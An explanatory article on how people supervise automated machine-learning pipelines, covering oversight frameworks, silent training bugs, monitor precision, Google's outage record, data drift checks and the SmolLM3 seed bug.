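# Human supervision of automated machine learning pipelines

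## What people supervise when training and deployment are automated

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a program, called a model, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A company that relies on a model usually refits it over time, because prices and customer habits change and the old model slowly gets worse. Engineers therefore build a pipeline, an automated sequence that turns data into a trained, tested and deployed model. They often schedule it to run every month or every night, and much of each run happens without anyone watching.

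Human supervision of a pipeline means noticing when it has gone wrong and putting it right. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It requires people to monitor the system and to intervene. Because oversight must be deliberate, an engineer who happens to glance at a chart does not count. Somebody must hold the job, with training and a place in the organisation.

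### The steps, and what people decide at each

The textbook chapter *Automating the ML Pipeline* uses the example of an online property marketplace that shows visitors an estimated value for each home. In the first stage, data collection, programs fetch sale records from a firm that gathers public notices, log which listings visitors open, and store the forms that estate agents fill in. People choose the sources, design the forms, and write checks for anomalies. Without those checks, the collecting program may go on storing nonsense after an outside supplier changes its data format.

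Training requires labels, which are the correct answers for the examples. For a home that has sold, the label is the sale price. For other homes, the marketplace can pay experts to estimate the values, or it can have them write short rules and use software to combine the rules' estimates into labels for any number of homes. Experts who write rules don't assess individual homes, and one bad rule can distort thousands of labels.

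Next, code cleans the data by removing outliers, filling in missing tax figures, and perhaps scoring a home's state of repair from photographs. Someone wrote that code for the data available at the time. If a later record has a date in an unfamiliar format, the code may crash or, worse, produce a wrong value and keep running.

During training, software repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the model's answers are from the labels. People choose the training method and its settings beforehand. They can watch a run, stop it, or restart it from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training.

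The pipeline then scores the finished model on labelled examples held back from training. This fixed set of tasks is called an evaluation, and a check that a model must pass before it reaches users is called a release gate. The scoring is automatic, but people choose the test's contents and the pass mark. They can also keep the final decision by requiring a person's signature before release.

If that signature is not required, a passing model goes straight to the website. Engineers usually reduce the risk with a canary release, which uses the new model for a small share of visitors first, and with rollback, a return to the earlier version if problems appear. The deployed model produces estimates far faster than anyone could read them. The live system must also prepare its inputs exactly as the training code did. If one counts the garage as floor area and the other does not, the result is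 training-serving skew, a difference between training data and live data caused by the pipeline.

Automated checks called monitors compare recent estimates with actual sales. If the estimates for one region have become inaccurate, a monitor can alert a data scientist or rerun the whole pipeline on newer sales without anyone requesting it.

Deciding what the model should predict, and for what purpose, is outside the sequence. In *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems*, Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys (2022) expected this to be the last phase to still need people.

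### Gates, switches and rules

When its new model is ready at midnight, the marketplace could hold it until a data scientist signs off, or release it at one o'clock unless somebody objects. A well-known scale of degrees of automation places these arrangements next to each other, but Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that they differ in kind. A data scientist whose signature is required is "in the loop", because no new model goes live without it, however routine signing has become. Someone who can object is "on the loop", because the model goes live by default and they have to act to stop it.

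People on the loop can act at different times. They can watch live and halt a release. They can read last week's logs and change how the pipeline makes next week's model, though this comes too late for visitors who saw last week's estimates. They can also set limits in advance, such as barring any automatic release from shifting the average estimate in any town by more than five per cent, and revise those limits after seeing how they work. Baum and Laux count all of this as on the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a separate term, "over the loop", for setting objectives and reviewing aggregate results, and the European Commission's ethics guidelines list "human-in-command" alongside "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop".

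Approval is the tightest control, but people begin to rubber-stamp when they have too much to approve. Watching depends on alertness, which fades when a system rarely fails, an effect psychologists call automation complacency. Someone who reviews only totals learns late about harm to any one person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layering these forms of supervision according to the stakes. The volume of work in a pipeline also supports this approach, since a person can study twelve releases a year but cannot approve a million estimates a day. One data scientist may well sign the releases, watch the canary deployment and write the limits. Baum and Laux treat this overlap of roles as a design problem. One difficulty is that the person who approved a model must then look for its faults.

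### What a supervisor needs

Giving a person the power to approve a deployment or shut a system off does not guarantee effective supervision. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and lists four conditions a person must meet to do it, which are causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, adopted the same four conditions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) collects cases in which supervision failed. The three cases below concern automated decisions about people, not the retraining of models, but supervision of retraining can fail in the same ways.

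A person has causal power if they can make a relevant difference. A broken stop button doesn't provide this power, and neither does a seat on a committee whose advice nobody has to follow. When the British exams regulator Ofqual standardised school grades by algorithm in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

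Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it. Job advisers in Poland's employment service could formally override a profiling algorithm between 2014 and 2019, but they lacked this access. The system presented its results in a form that was hard to check against the individual case, and the advisers had heavy workloads and little training. Some local managers also forbade overrides, so their advisers lacked causal power too.

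Self-control is the ability to choose an action and follow through with it, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues count oversight of a fleet of self-driving vehicles as ineffective if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The remaining condition is fitting intentions, which were absent in Australia's Robodebt scheme of 2016 to 2019. The scheme matched tax records against welfare claims and issued debt notices. Staff could in theory override the notices, but management set targets for volume, and many notices went out without proper review.

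According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, and supervision is effective when that person also has fitting intentions. On this account, an engineer who signs the release form but cannot see the test results is not morally responsible for a bad release, even if the job description says otherwise. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control in such arrangements, where people carry responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Sterz and colleagues are deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because the answer varies with the setting, but this leaves the hard judgement to whoever designs the job.

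The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes questions about whether operators can halt the entire system without fear of reprisal and whether they have a maximum workload per shift. The EDPS also warns that a system that needs frequent human rescue should not be in production. The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for some systems.

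### Faults that raise no error

In a pipeline, epistemic access is often the hardest condition to meet, because many faults are silent. They lower a model's quality while every component keeps running without an error message. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, the shared software that teams use to train models. Of those bugs, 24.3% had produced wrong results without a crash.

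Amazon uses a system called Plumbline to check the training of large language models. In September and October 2026 it found 61 problems across five models and three frameworks, and 32 of them were silent. One arose when a framework loaded gpt-oss-20b, an openly released OpenAI model. The loading code swapped rows and columns in some of the model's matrices, which shape checks could not catch because the matrices were square. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. Anyone who knew the expected value would have spotted the fault at the first step, but the loss then fell as it does in a healthy run, so the fault was not apparent from the falling curve alone.

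A monitor therefore needs a standard of correct behaviour. Wen and colleagues compare each part of a run with a reference that the code under test did not produce, such as the model's official files or an independent calculation of the same step. These comparisons were the first to reveal 29 of the 32 silent problems. Amazon's checks on whole runs, which test only whether training follows its recipe and stays stable, were the first to find 21 problems, one of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed those checks. *TTrace* (2025), which presents another tool for finding such bugs, also warns that faulty and correct training programs can have similar loss curves.

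A good reference implementation is not always available. For one new model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no independent implementation existed at the versions tested, so Plumbline gave no verdict on its layers. Where a framework borrows the reference's own code, the comparison misses any bug in that code. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach with TrainCheck, a tool that infers rules from runs known to be good and tests new runs against them, though the rules can inherit any faults in those earlier runs. *torchtest2* (2026) uses hand-written rules, which need no earlier run but cover only what their author thought of.

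After release, the standard is even less clear. Monitors often look for drift, a change over time in the data a model receives or in how that data relates to the right answer. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop whose records show a sudden drop in page visits from younger users. If an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers explains the drop, the engineer should wait. If a rival's sale has changed how young people shop, the model needs retraining. If someone altered a data format upstream, the pipeline needs repair. The alert looks the same in all three cases. Comparing predictions with what actually happened is the obvious way to settle the question, but the outcomes may take months to arrive, and an average over all users can hide a failure confined to one group.

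### How much a flag is worth

Even with a sound standard, a monitor misses some real faults and flags some sound items. Recall is the share of real faults that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags. TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 real silent errors that Jiang and colleagues had reproduced, a recall of 90% on that set. The person reading the flags most wants to know the monitor's precision, the share of flags that point to a real fault, which neither recall nor the false positive rate measures.

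Precision depends on the base rate of faults, or how common they are. For example, a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate might screen 10,000 batches of sale records.

| | 1,000 items faulty | 10 items faulty |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 900 | 9 |
| Faults missed | 100 | 1 |
| False flags | 450 | about 500 |
| Precision | 67% | under 2% |

Both columns describe the same monitor. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and a share *p* of faulty items, its precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so most flagged items are false alarms.

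The number of faults changes the work of the person reading the flags. With 1,000 faults, two flags in three are real, and each deserves a proper look. With 10, which is closer to the case of a pipeline that mostly works, the reader opens about 56 flags for every real fault. At ten minutes a flag, checking them all takes about 85 hours. A reader who dismisses every flag unopened will be right 98% of the time but will miss every fault the monitor caught. Engineers call this alert fatigue, and Leest and colleagues trace it to people setting thresholds without knowing what normal looks like.

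Raising the threshold reduces false flags but usually lowers recall, and the range of workable thresholds can be narrow. One of Plumbline's checks fails a training step when its error exceeds four times the measured noise. In the runs that Wen and colleagues examined, steps with no known defect reached 3.44 times the noise, and the defective steps that failed started at 4.35 times. A second check on the flagged items helps more. If it has the same error rates as the first monitor and its mistakes are independent, it leaves about 8 true flags and 25 false ones, so about one flag in four is real, but it misses roughly one more fault. The EDPS checklist suggests planting artificial anomalies among the items that operators review. This gives tired operators something to find and lets the organisation measure their recall.

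### Seeing, stopping and answering

When a pipeline does harm, the question of who was supervising it has three parts: who could see the fault, who could stop the work, and who answered for the result. Different people often fill these roles. At the property marketplace, an analyst may notice absurd estimates during a canary release while only the engineer on call can roll the model back. The rollback then depends on escalation, the passing of a warning to someone with the authority to act on it. The manager who set the canary's limits months earlier may have to explain the damage.

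Supervision can also be split between organisations. The provider builds a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work. A deployer may see the results go wrong but be unable to inspect the training data, while the provider, which could fix the model, never sees those cases. Sterz and colleagues allow several parties to be responsible for the same risk, provided each had the power, the knowledge and the self-control to deal with it. Accountability, the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, is separate from responsibility and can fall on someone who had none of the three.

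## Faults in a model retrained on live data: Google's outage record

Google retrains some of its models continuously. Each pipeline reads new data as it arrives, updates its model and puts the new version into use, so engineers have no single release day on which to inspect everything. After a serious failure, they write a postmortem, a report on what went wrong, why, and how to prevent a repeat. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of such experience to explain the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest continuous pipelines. Both were site reliability engineers who kept Google's services running.

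### Ninety-six outages

Papasian and Underwood classified each outage by whether it centred on machine learning or could have happened in other software, and separately by whether it arose because the pipeline was distributed. A distributed system spreads its work over many machines, which have to pass data to each other in the right order. An outage can involve both machine learning and distribution, or neither.

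Most of the outages had little to do with machine learning. The abstract gives no figures, but *data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), a set of lecture notes for a Stanford course, counts 96 outages, of which 60, or 62.5%, had no direct machine-learning cause. Typically, the scheduler that starts each step made a mistake, or the code that joins records from several sources matched them wrongly. McGlohon, in *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk by another Google engineer, summarises the same study as 30% "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". The 30% is lower than the 37.5%, or 36 outages, that the lecture notes leave for machine learning, perhaps because McGlohon's "inherent" is a stricter test.

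An outage can damage the model even if its cause has nothing to do with machine learning. For example, if a join attaches the wrong sale price to each home, the model learns from wrong answers, and the first visible symptom is a bad estimate. Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, said that once a model is stable, its quality problems often come from stalled pipelines, resource shortages or the configuration of the live system. Model developers know what the model should do, while reliability engineers know the machinery that probably broke. Underwood called the question of who should handle such problems "unsolved".

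The record includes only faults that someone noticed. Engineers notice a crashed scheduler within minutes, but they may never notice that a model has become slightly worse. If they noticed nine in ten ordinary software failures but only half of the failures specific to machine learning, the 60 ordinary and 36 machine learning outages on record would imply about 67 and 72 real ones, and machine learning would be the larger source. Those detection rates are invented. Whether ordinary failures really are the majority depends on the true rates, which nobody knows. In *Nothing to Recommend It*, a talk on diagnosing outages, Underwood (2021) said that model quality is so hard to monitor that many incidents are "detected first in public".

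The record also comes from one company with unusually large systems. A firm that trains its model on a single machine is less exposed to distributed failures, so its faults may not occur in the same proportions as Google's. The 96 outages don't give a failure rate either, since calculating one would require the number of successful updates. The study is better evidence about where to look first when a pipeline has visibly broken, and it supports checking the scheduler and the data before the learning method.

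### Checks on incoming data

A pipeline's first check on incoming data is usually a schema, a written description of what each field should contain. At the property marketplace, the schema might require floor area to be a number between 10 and 2,000 square metres, with no more than 2% of values missing, and property type to be "flat", "terraced" or "detached". Software compares every new batch with these rules and raises an alarm or stops the run if it breaks one. By 2019 hundreds of product teams at Google were using a validation system to check several petabytes of data a day, according to ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper*, a column that summarises research papers.

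When data doesn't match the schema, a person still has to decide which is wrong. If "houseboat" appears under property type, the supplier may have made an error, or the marketplace may have started listing houseboats. Slides from Google (2018) list new fields, new values and unexpected blanks among the input changes that cause problems.

A value can satisfy the schema and still be wrong. If a supplier switches from square metres to square feet, a home of 90 square metres arrives as 969, which is inside the permitted range. The pipeline therefore also compares today's batch with yesterday's, and the average floor area would jump more than tenfold overnight. This comparison detects sudden changes but can miss gradual ones. A share that moves by one percentage point a day will pass every day, even though it moves 30 points in a month.

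Comparing the training data with the data the live model receives catches gradual changes, because the training data stays fixed until the next retraining. It also catches training-serving skew, a mismatch between the two that can exist from the first day. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, which draws on Google's experience, gives the example of a field that means postcode in training but that the live system treats as a cost without crashing, because both are numbers.

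For a field with a fixed set of categories, engineers need a single number for how far two batches differ. A simple choice is the largest difference in any category's share:

d = max |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of category *i* in the training data and *q*ᵢ is its share in use.

| Property type | Share in training | Share in use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
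| Terraced | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Detached | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The largest difference is 0.15, so an alarm set at 0.10 goes off. An engineer can interpret the result directly, since it means some category's share has moved by 15 percentage points.

A statistical test, which checks whether chance could explain the difference, is the wrong tool for huge batches. With a million records in each batch, a move from 50.0% to 50.3% is far too large to be chance, but it would rarely matter. The largest-difference measure doesn't flag such a move, but it can also miss a big one. If a field has 20 equally common categories, and ten of them rise from 5% to 9% while the other ten fall to 1%, 40% of the records have changed category but d is only 0.04. A rare category can also vanish without bringing d near the threshold. For these fields, engineers need a lower threshold or a measure that adds up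 the differences.

### Replacing the old model

Sound data can still produce a poor model, and the release gate is meant to stop such models. When the subject changes over time, O'Reilly recommends holding out examples that are more recent than the training data. For house prices, that means training on sales up to May and testing on sales from June.

A pass mark set relative to the previous model can let error grow with each retraining. Suppose the marketplace accepts a new model if its average error is at most half a percentage point higher than its predecessor's. Ten models in a row could each pass while the error grew by as much as five points in total. A fixed limit on every model's error, regardless of its predecessor's, prevents this.

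Held-out data also shares the faults of its source. If the supplier's prices are wrong in both the training and test records, a model that reproduces the wrong prices will score well. O'Reilly suggests a "golden set" of hand-built queries and expected answers. At the marketplace, this could be 200 homes that valuers have inspected. Such a set doesn't depend on the daily feed, so it can expose an error that affects the whole feed. However, its answers go out of date, so someone has to maintain them.

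O'Reilly attributes many machine-learning outages at Google to new models that were worse than the old ones or had a format the live system could not use. The format problem was common enough that Google's infrastructure now checks that a model is compatible with the live software before accepting it.

A canary release then tests the model on real traffic. In one outage that O'Reilly describes, the format of the live inputs had changed and nobody had updated the model. The pipeline did not try the new data on a canary first, so users received less useful suggestions and clicked on fewer of them. Engineers can also send every input to both the old and new models and compare the outputs, or show the new model to a growing share of users. With a gradual release, they can return to the old model quickly because it is still running.

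A small canary can detect only large effects. If 5% of visitors normally click on a listing and the new model lowers this to 4%, a canary of 1,000 visitors should produce about 40 clicks instead of 50. The count varies by about seven by chance, so the loss is easy to miss. With 20,000 visitors, the expected count is 800 instead of 1,000, and the chance variation is only about 30. Even a large canary can miss a fault that affects few users or appears only after weeks. Canary releases missed some faults in Anthropic's Claude models in 2025.

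If the new model does harm, engineers roll back to a saved earlier one. After early outages from bad models, teams at Google wrote rollback procedures and practised them, which let engineers limit the damage within the hour in later incidents. This is Google's own account and has no comparison group, but it makes sense because switching to a saved model takes far less time than finding the fault.

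Rollback can fail when the surrounding software has changed. In one outage of a worldwide Google service, new models were incompatible with older software still in production, which also slowed the rollback. According to the 2018 Google slides, old models may be unusable after the inputs change, and most teams had no fallback that worked without machine learning. Restoring a model also does not remove faulty records from storage, and if they remain there, the next retraining can reproduce the fault.

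O'Reilly considers it second best to rely on a person to step in and roll back a bad model, and recommends automating as much of the process as possible. People then do more of their supervision beforehand, by setting the thresholds, building the golden set and rehearsing the rollback.

### Drift alarms and late labels

A drift alarm measures changes in the data, which don't always harm the model. In the table above, the share of detached homes rose from 20% to 35%, and the alarm reads 0.15 however this affects the model's error. If the average error is 6% for every property type, the overall error stays at 6%. If it is 4% for flats, 6% for terraced homes and 12% for detached homes, the overall error rises from 6.2% to 7.4%. With flats at 12% and detached homes at 4% instead, the overall error falls from 8.6% to 7.4%.

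Real drift can also have causes that retraining will not fix. *Nothing to Recommend It* describes a real outage, which Underwood anonymised by setting it at an online yarn shop. Customer support reported several days of strange search results, and the finance team reported falling revenue. No automated alarm had gone off. The engineers found nothing wrong with the model's configuration or the live system, so they compared 100,000 customer queries from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier. Warm weather had shifted demand to lighter yarn, and the shop's best supplier of light yarn had almost none in stock. The model made odd recommendations because it could not recommend products the shop did not have. To work this out, the engineers had to talk to support, finance and retail managers.

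The opposite failure is harder to see. Suppose a bank trains a model to detect fraud, then starts to also count as fraud any payments that customers were tricked into making. The payments look the same as before, so d is zero for every field. But the correct label for some of them has changed, and the old model will keep approving them. Comparing inputs cannot reveal this, because what changed is the relation between the inputs and the labels.

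The bank could resolve both cases with true outcomes, but it has to wait for them. Customers typically have one to three months to dispute a card payment, according to the lecture notes, and until that period ends the bank can't safely assume that an undisputed payment was legitimate. By the time the labels show that a fraud model has failed, the fraudulent payments it missed may have bankrupted a small business.

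Waiting less time before labeling data produces labels sooner but makes them less accurate. In a 2021 study, Twitter's advertising team found that most ad clicks came within five minutes, but some came hours later. A pipeline that records "no click" after ten minutes will therefore label some successful ads as failures, and a model trained on those labels will underestimate how often people click.

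Some outcomes are never observed. If a bank blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, describe teams that solve this by not acting on the model's predictions for a small share of traffic, so they can see what happens without intervention. Other teams could not do this because of regulation or the harm it would allow.

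A model that retrains on live data can also damage its own training set. If a shop ranks one song slightly above another, more people see and click on the higher one, and those clicks count as evidence for its rank when the next model is trained. A practitioner interviewed for *It Comes in Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) said the company's remedy is to tag the traffic that no model has influenced and retrain only on that.

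### Monitoring practice since the Google study

More recent research uses interviews with engineers about how they supervise pipelines, instead of outage counts. Engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) said that running deployed models took more human intervention than building them, the opposite of what the interviewers had expected. Teams kept models working through on-call rotations, hand-written rules and regular inspection.

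Leest and colleagues held seven group sessions with 37 practitioners at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Data faults were the dominant kind of failure in six of the seven sessions. In Google's record, too, most failures arose outside the learning method, although that record counts outages and this study counts sessions. The 2022 lecture notes predicted that the share of ordinary software failures would fall as tools improved, but the sessions neither confirm nor refute this.

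The sessions also revealed faults that would be missing from an outage record for a long time. One team discovered after a few months that a filter had been removing a quarter of its data. Comparing each batch with the previous day's would have shown the loss only on the day the filter went in, since every later batch was equally short. Another team spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms from its model to a configuration change in how it loaded source data. Maps of how data flowed through the pipeline came up in only two of the seven sessions, and one team with such a map quickly found the filter behind a drop in its samples.

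Teams with many monitors reported many false alarms, and one practitioner said the difficulty was that the measurements "naturally go up or down". That practitioner's team reacts only when several signals move together, such as the share of missing values and the model's predictions. This cuts false alarms, but the team may overlook a fault that shows in only one signal. Elsewhere, one participant described colleagues as "our monitoring tool" because staff outside the technical team noticed and reported odd results.

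There is little evidence on which monitoring methods work best. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a method or tool. Forty-five of the 78 contained no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated monitoring in live production. The review also found that software does much of the detecting and reporting, while people still do much of the work of setting up monitors, investigating alarms and responding. No source covered a whole production system, which makes it hard to trace a bad prediction back to a fault several steps earlier.

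Shome and colleagues suggest why so much of this work comes late, drawing on interviews with 13 practitioners in Europe about turning prototypes into automated pipelines. Data scientists usually build a prototype in a notebook, a document in which they run a few lines of code at a time and see the result under each step. They notice a strange table or an empty column as they go, and decide whether to continue. Once the pipeline is automated, nobody is watching each step, so engineers have to write checks instead. Shome and colleagues call the postponed work "oversight debt". One practitioner had written tests that stop the pipeline when data quality is too low, to keep bad figures out of reports. Others had set alerts for missing data or for a fall in automatically approved insurance claims, but still compared predictions with those of previous weeks by eye to find gradual decline.

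One of the 13 practitioners recalled a case in which developers did not tell the operations team about certain decisions, to save time on coordination. A change to a database query then introduced errors that did not stop the pipeline. The model gradually became less accurate, and the errors affected business decisions. The practitioner said the change could have been disastrous, with damage close to millions of euros. This is one person's recollection, and the study gives no measured loss. The company added automated alerts for such errors after the incident.

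## A hidden bug in a pretraining run: SmolLM3

Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models and training software, also found a fault in SmolLM3, a language model it built in 2025, by comparing it with earlier results. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training it on 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, kept 384 graphics processors (GPUs) busy for nearly a month. The team describes what went wrong in *The Smol Training Playbook*.

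The SmolLM3 bug occurred during pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text and code. A shop that retrains its model every night can replace a bad version the next night, whereas pretraining is too expensive to repeat casually. Each update also builds on earlier ones, so a fault costs more the longer it goes unnoticed.

### Trial runs and the first launch

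Before launch, the team compared designs and data in short trial runs called ablations. It ran more than 100 of them over the whole project. Its rule was to change one thing at a time and to test even two-line edits. Trials of the full-size model used up to 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the planned total. The engineers also used a checklist to confirm that the pipeline ran end to end.

Within hours of launch, throughput (the number of tokens processed per second) fell steeply, which had not happened in any trial. The engineers listed what had changed since the trials: a much larger dataset, a longer planned run, and perhaps the state of the hardware. They saw in their charts that the worst falls were linked to slow disk reads. The 24 terabytes of training data had pushed a shared storage system to its limit, so it kept moving files to a slower remote store, and the GPUs waited while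 it fetched them back. The team copied the data to each server's own disks. A replacement server would have needed an hour and a half to copy everything, so the team kept a spare with the data already loaded.

Sharp drops in training speed continued. The engineers could reproduce them on any single server, which ruled out a broken machine. When they cut the planned length of the run from about 3 million steps to 32,000, the drops became smaller. This pointed to the data loader, the code that feeds text to the GPUs, which was building an index that grew with the number of steps. The trials had been too short to reveal the problem. The team switched to the loader it had used for SmolLM2, its previous model.

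The loss became noisier with that loader. The engineers remembered a similar pattern from an old bug. The loader was taking consecutive passages from the same document, so one long, low-quality code file could fill a whole batch, the set of examples used for a single update. They shuffled the passages in advance, which took about an hour, and relaunched the run.

### One seed for two GPUs

For two days the loss fell smoothly and throughput held steady. At around 1 trillion tokens, the team ran its usual tests on a checkpoint and found that it scored lower than SmolLM2 had at the same stage, even though SmolLM2 has only 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on what the team considered a worse data mixture.

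The fault came from how the team had divided the model. SmolLM3 was too large to train on one GPU, so the engineers split its matrices between two, a method called tensor parallelism. At the start of training, each GPU fills its part of a matrix with random numbers, generated from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Each GPU should have had its own seed, but both used the same one, so the two parts started with the same numbers.

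A small example shows why this matters. Suppose each GPU holds one unit of a network, and the network adds their outputs:

*y* = *v*₁*f*(*w*₁·*x*) + *v*₂*f*(*w*₂·*x*)

Here *x* is the input, *f* is a fixed function, and the *w*s and *v*s are weights that training adjusts. The correction to *w*₁ depends on the error in *y* and on *x*, *v*₁ and *w*₁. If *w*₁ = *w*₂ and *v*₁ = *v*₂, both units receive the same correction at every step, so they remain copies of each other. The output is then always 2*v*₁*f*(*w*₁·*x*), which a single unit could produce.

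In a real model, parts that start out identical may not stay that way. For instance, if the GPUs divide the table that turns tokens into numbers, each part handles different tokens, so the parts soon diverge. Hugging Face reports only that the matching seeds left the weights correlated and made training less efficient. Still, the simplified example suggests how a model with 3 billion parameters could perform like one with little more than half as many.

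It also explains why training appeared to work. Duplicated units still learn, so the loss fell and the test scores rose. Throughput was normal because a GPU takes just as long to multiply redundant numbers as useful ones. The engineers also could not look up the correct loss. SmolLM3 divided text into tokens differently from SmolLM2, so the two models' losses were not directly comparable, although their test scores were.

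The team had already tested each change to the design and the data in trials, so it suspected the few remaining differences in the training software. The most obvious was tensor parallelism, which SmolLM2 had not needed. The full-size trials had used it too, but their results had made sense, probably because the team was comparing them with one another and they all had the same bug.

To test the suspicion, the engineers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's setup, once with split matrices and once with whole ones. The split version had a higher loss and lower scores. They compared the two versions' weights, traced the problem to the seeds, and fixed it by adding each GPU's number to its seed. The split and whole versions then matched. As a further check, the engineers trained 3-billion-parameter models with the old and new recipes and confirmed that both beat SmolLM2. They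 had found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap.

The bug may also have affected an earlier decision. In the trials, two newer optimizers (the algorithms that turn errors into weight changes) became unstable more often at 3 billion parameters, so the team chose an older, steadier one. Hugging Face suspects that the seeds contributed to the instability but has not confirmed it.

### What each signal can miss

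The loss is the easiest signal to obtain, since training computes it at every step. It is useful for detecting sudden failures but is a poor measure of ability. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages because encyclopedia text is easier to predict, but the model is not necessarily more capable. The loss is also averaged over all kinds of text, which can hide a weakness in mathematics.

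Engineers also watch the gradient norm, the overall size of the correction that training is about to make. A sudden rise can warn of instability, but because the norm combines the effects of millions of operations, a small fault can go unnoticed for a long time. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on more than a thousand GPUs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, in which a timing bug on one GPU corrupted a few rows of a table. At the first affected step, the loss was between 4 and 5 and differed from that of a correct run by only 0.00001. An alert on the gradient norm eventually went off, and expert developers then spent five days changing settings without finding the cause.

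Engineers can use throughput to detect waste, such as GPUs waiting for data, but not to check whether the calculations are right. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives an example of waste from the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. When its developers went from 16 servers to 60, throughput fell from 5,500 tokens per second to 4,267, and they had to reorganise how the servers shared the work.

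Checkpoint scores are the closest measure of what the team wants to know, but they arrive late and are noisy. To save time in its trials, Hugging Face used only 1,000 questions from most of its tests. If a model gets half of them right, its score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point gap on one test could easily be noise. Models also struggle to choose between lettered answers early in training, so the team checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability.

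Engineers can check a training run against a reference run, provided the reference does not have the same fault. SmolLM2 worked as a reference because the team had trained it without tensor parallelism and had results from its intermediate checkpoints. OpGuard, a tool by Zhou and colleagues, makes a much stricter comparison. It records a short fingerprint of the numbers at each major operation and finds the first place where two runs differ by even one bit. It has helped diagnose 20 bugs at ByteDance, in minutes instead of days. However, engineers usually start both runs from the same checkpoint. If Hugging Face had done that with a faulty SmolLM3 checkpoint, both runs would have started with the bad weights and might well have matched.

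### Restarting or repairing

Fixing the seed mid-run would not have helped, because the seed matters only when the GPUs initialize the weight matrices. The team had to either accept the damaged weights or restart the run.

The team was aiming for about 13,500 to 14,000 tokens per second, which fits the length of the run only if the figure is per GPU. At that speed, a trillion tokens takes roughly 20,000 GPU-hours. Finishing the faulty run would have taken about 200,000 more GPU-hours, and starting again would take about 220,000. With 10% more computing, the team could get a proper 3-billion-parameter model instead of one that performed like SmolLM2 and took almost twice as much computing to train. The choice would have been much harder if the team had found the bug at 8 trillion tokens, when finishing would have taken about 60,000 GPU-hours and starting again still 220,000.

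Hugging Face's own accounts put the total cost of the restart and debugging at a sixth of the main run.

| Work | GPUs | Days | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 384 | 30 | 276,480 |
| Trials for pretraining | 192 | 15 | 69,120 |
| Trials for later training stages | 192 | 10 | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 384 / 192 | 3 / 4 | 46,080 |
| Total | | | 437,760 |

The finished model outperformed two rivals of similar size, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025).

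Engineers can repair many other problems mid-run. The most common is a sudden jump in the loss, called a loss spike. Some spikes pass without intervention, while others are the start of a collapse. Engineers can return to a checkpoint from before the spike and skip the data that preceded it, or change the training settings. The height of a spike does not reliably indicate how much harm it does. In experiments with deliberately introduced hardware errors, *TrainSDC* (2026) compares the largest change in the loss with the change that remains at the end of training. Some large deviations faded, while other errors biased later updates and did permanent damage. Engineers may also roll back a run that has no numerical problems, as Anthropic did in 2026 because of behaviour its model had learned.

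### Machines that stop

After the restart, SmolLM3's training was mostly uneventful, with occasional restarts when a server failed. Larger runs stop much more often because they use more machines, and one failure can halt the whole run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on about 16,000 GPUs was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused roughly 78% of the unexpected ones. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work, and software handled the rest.

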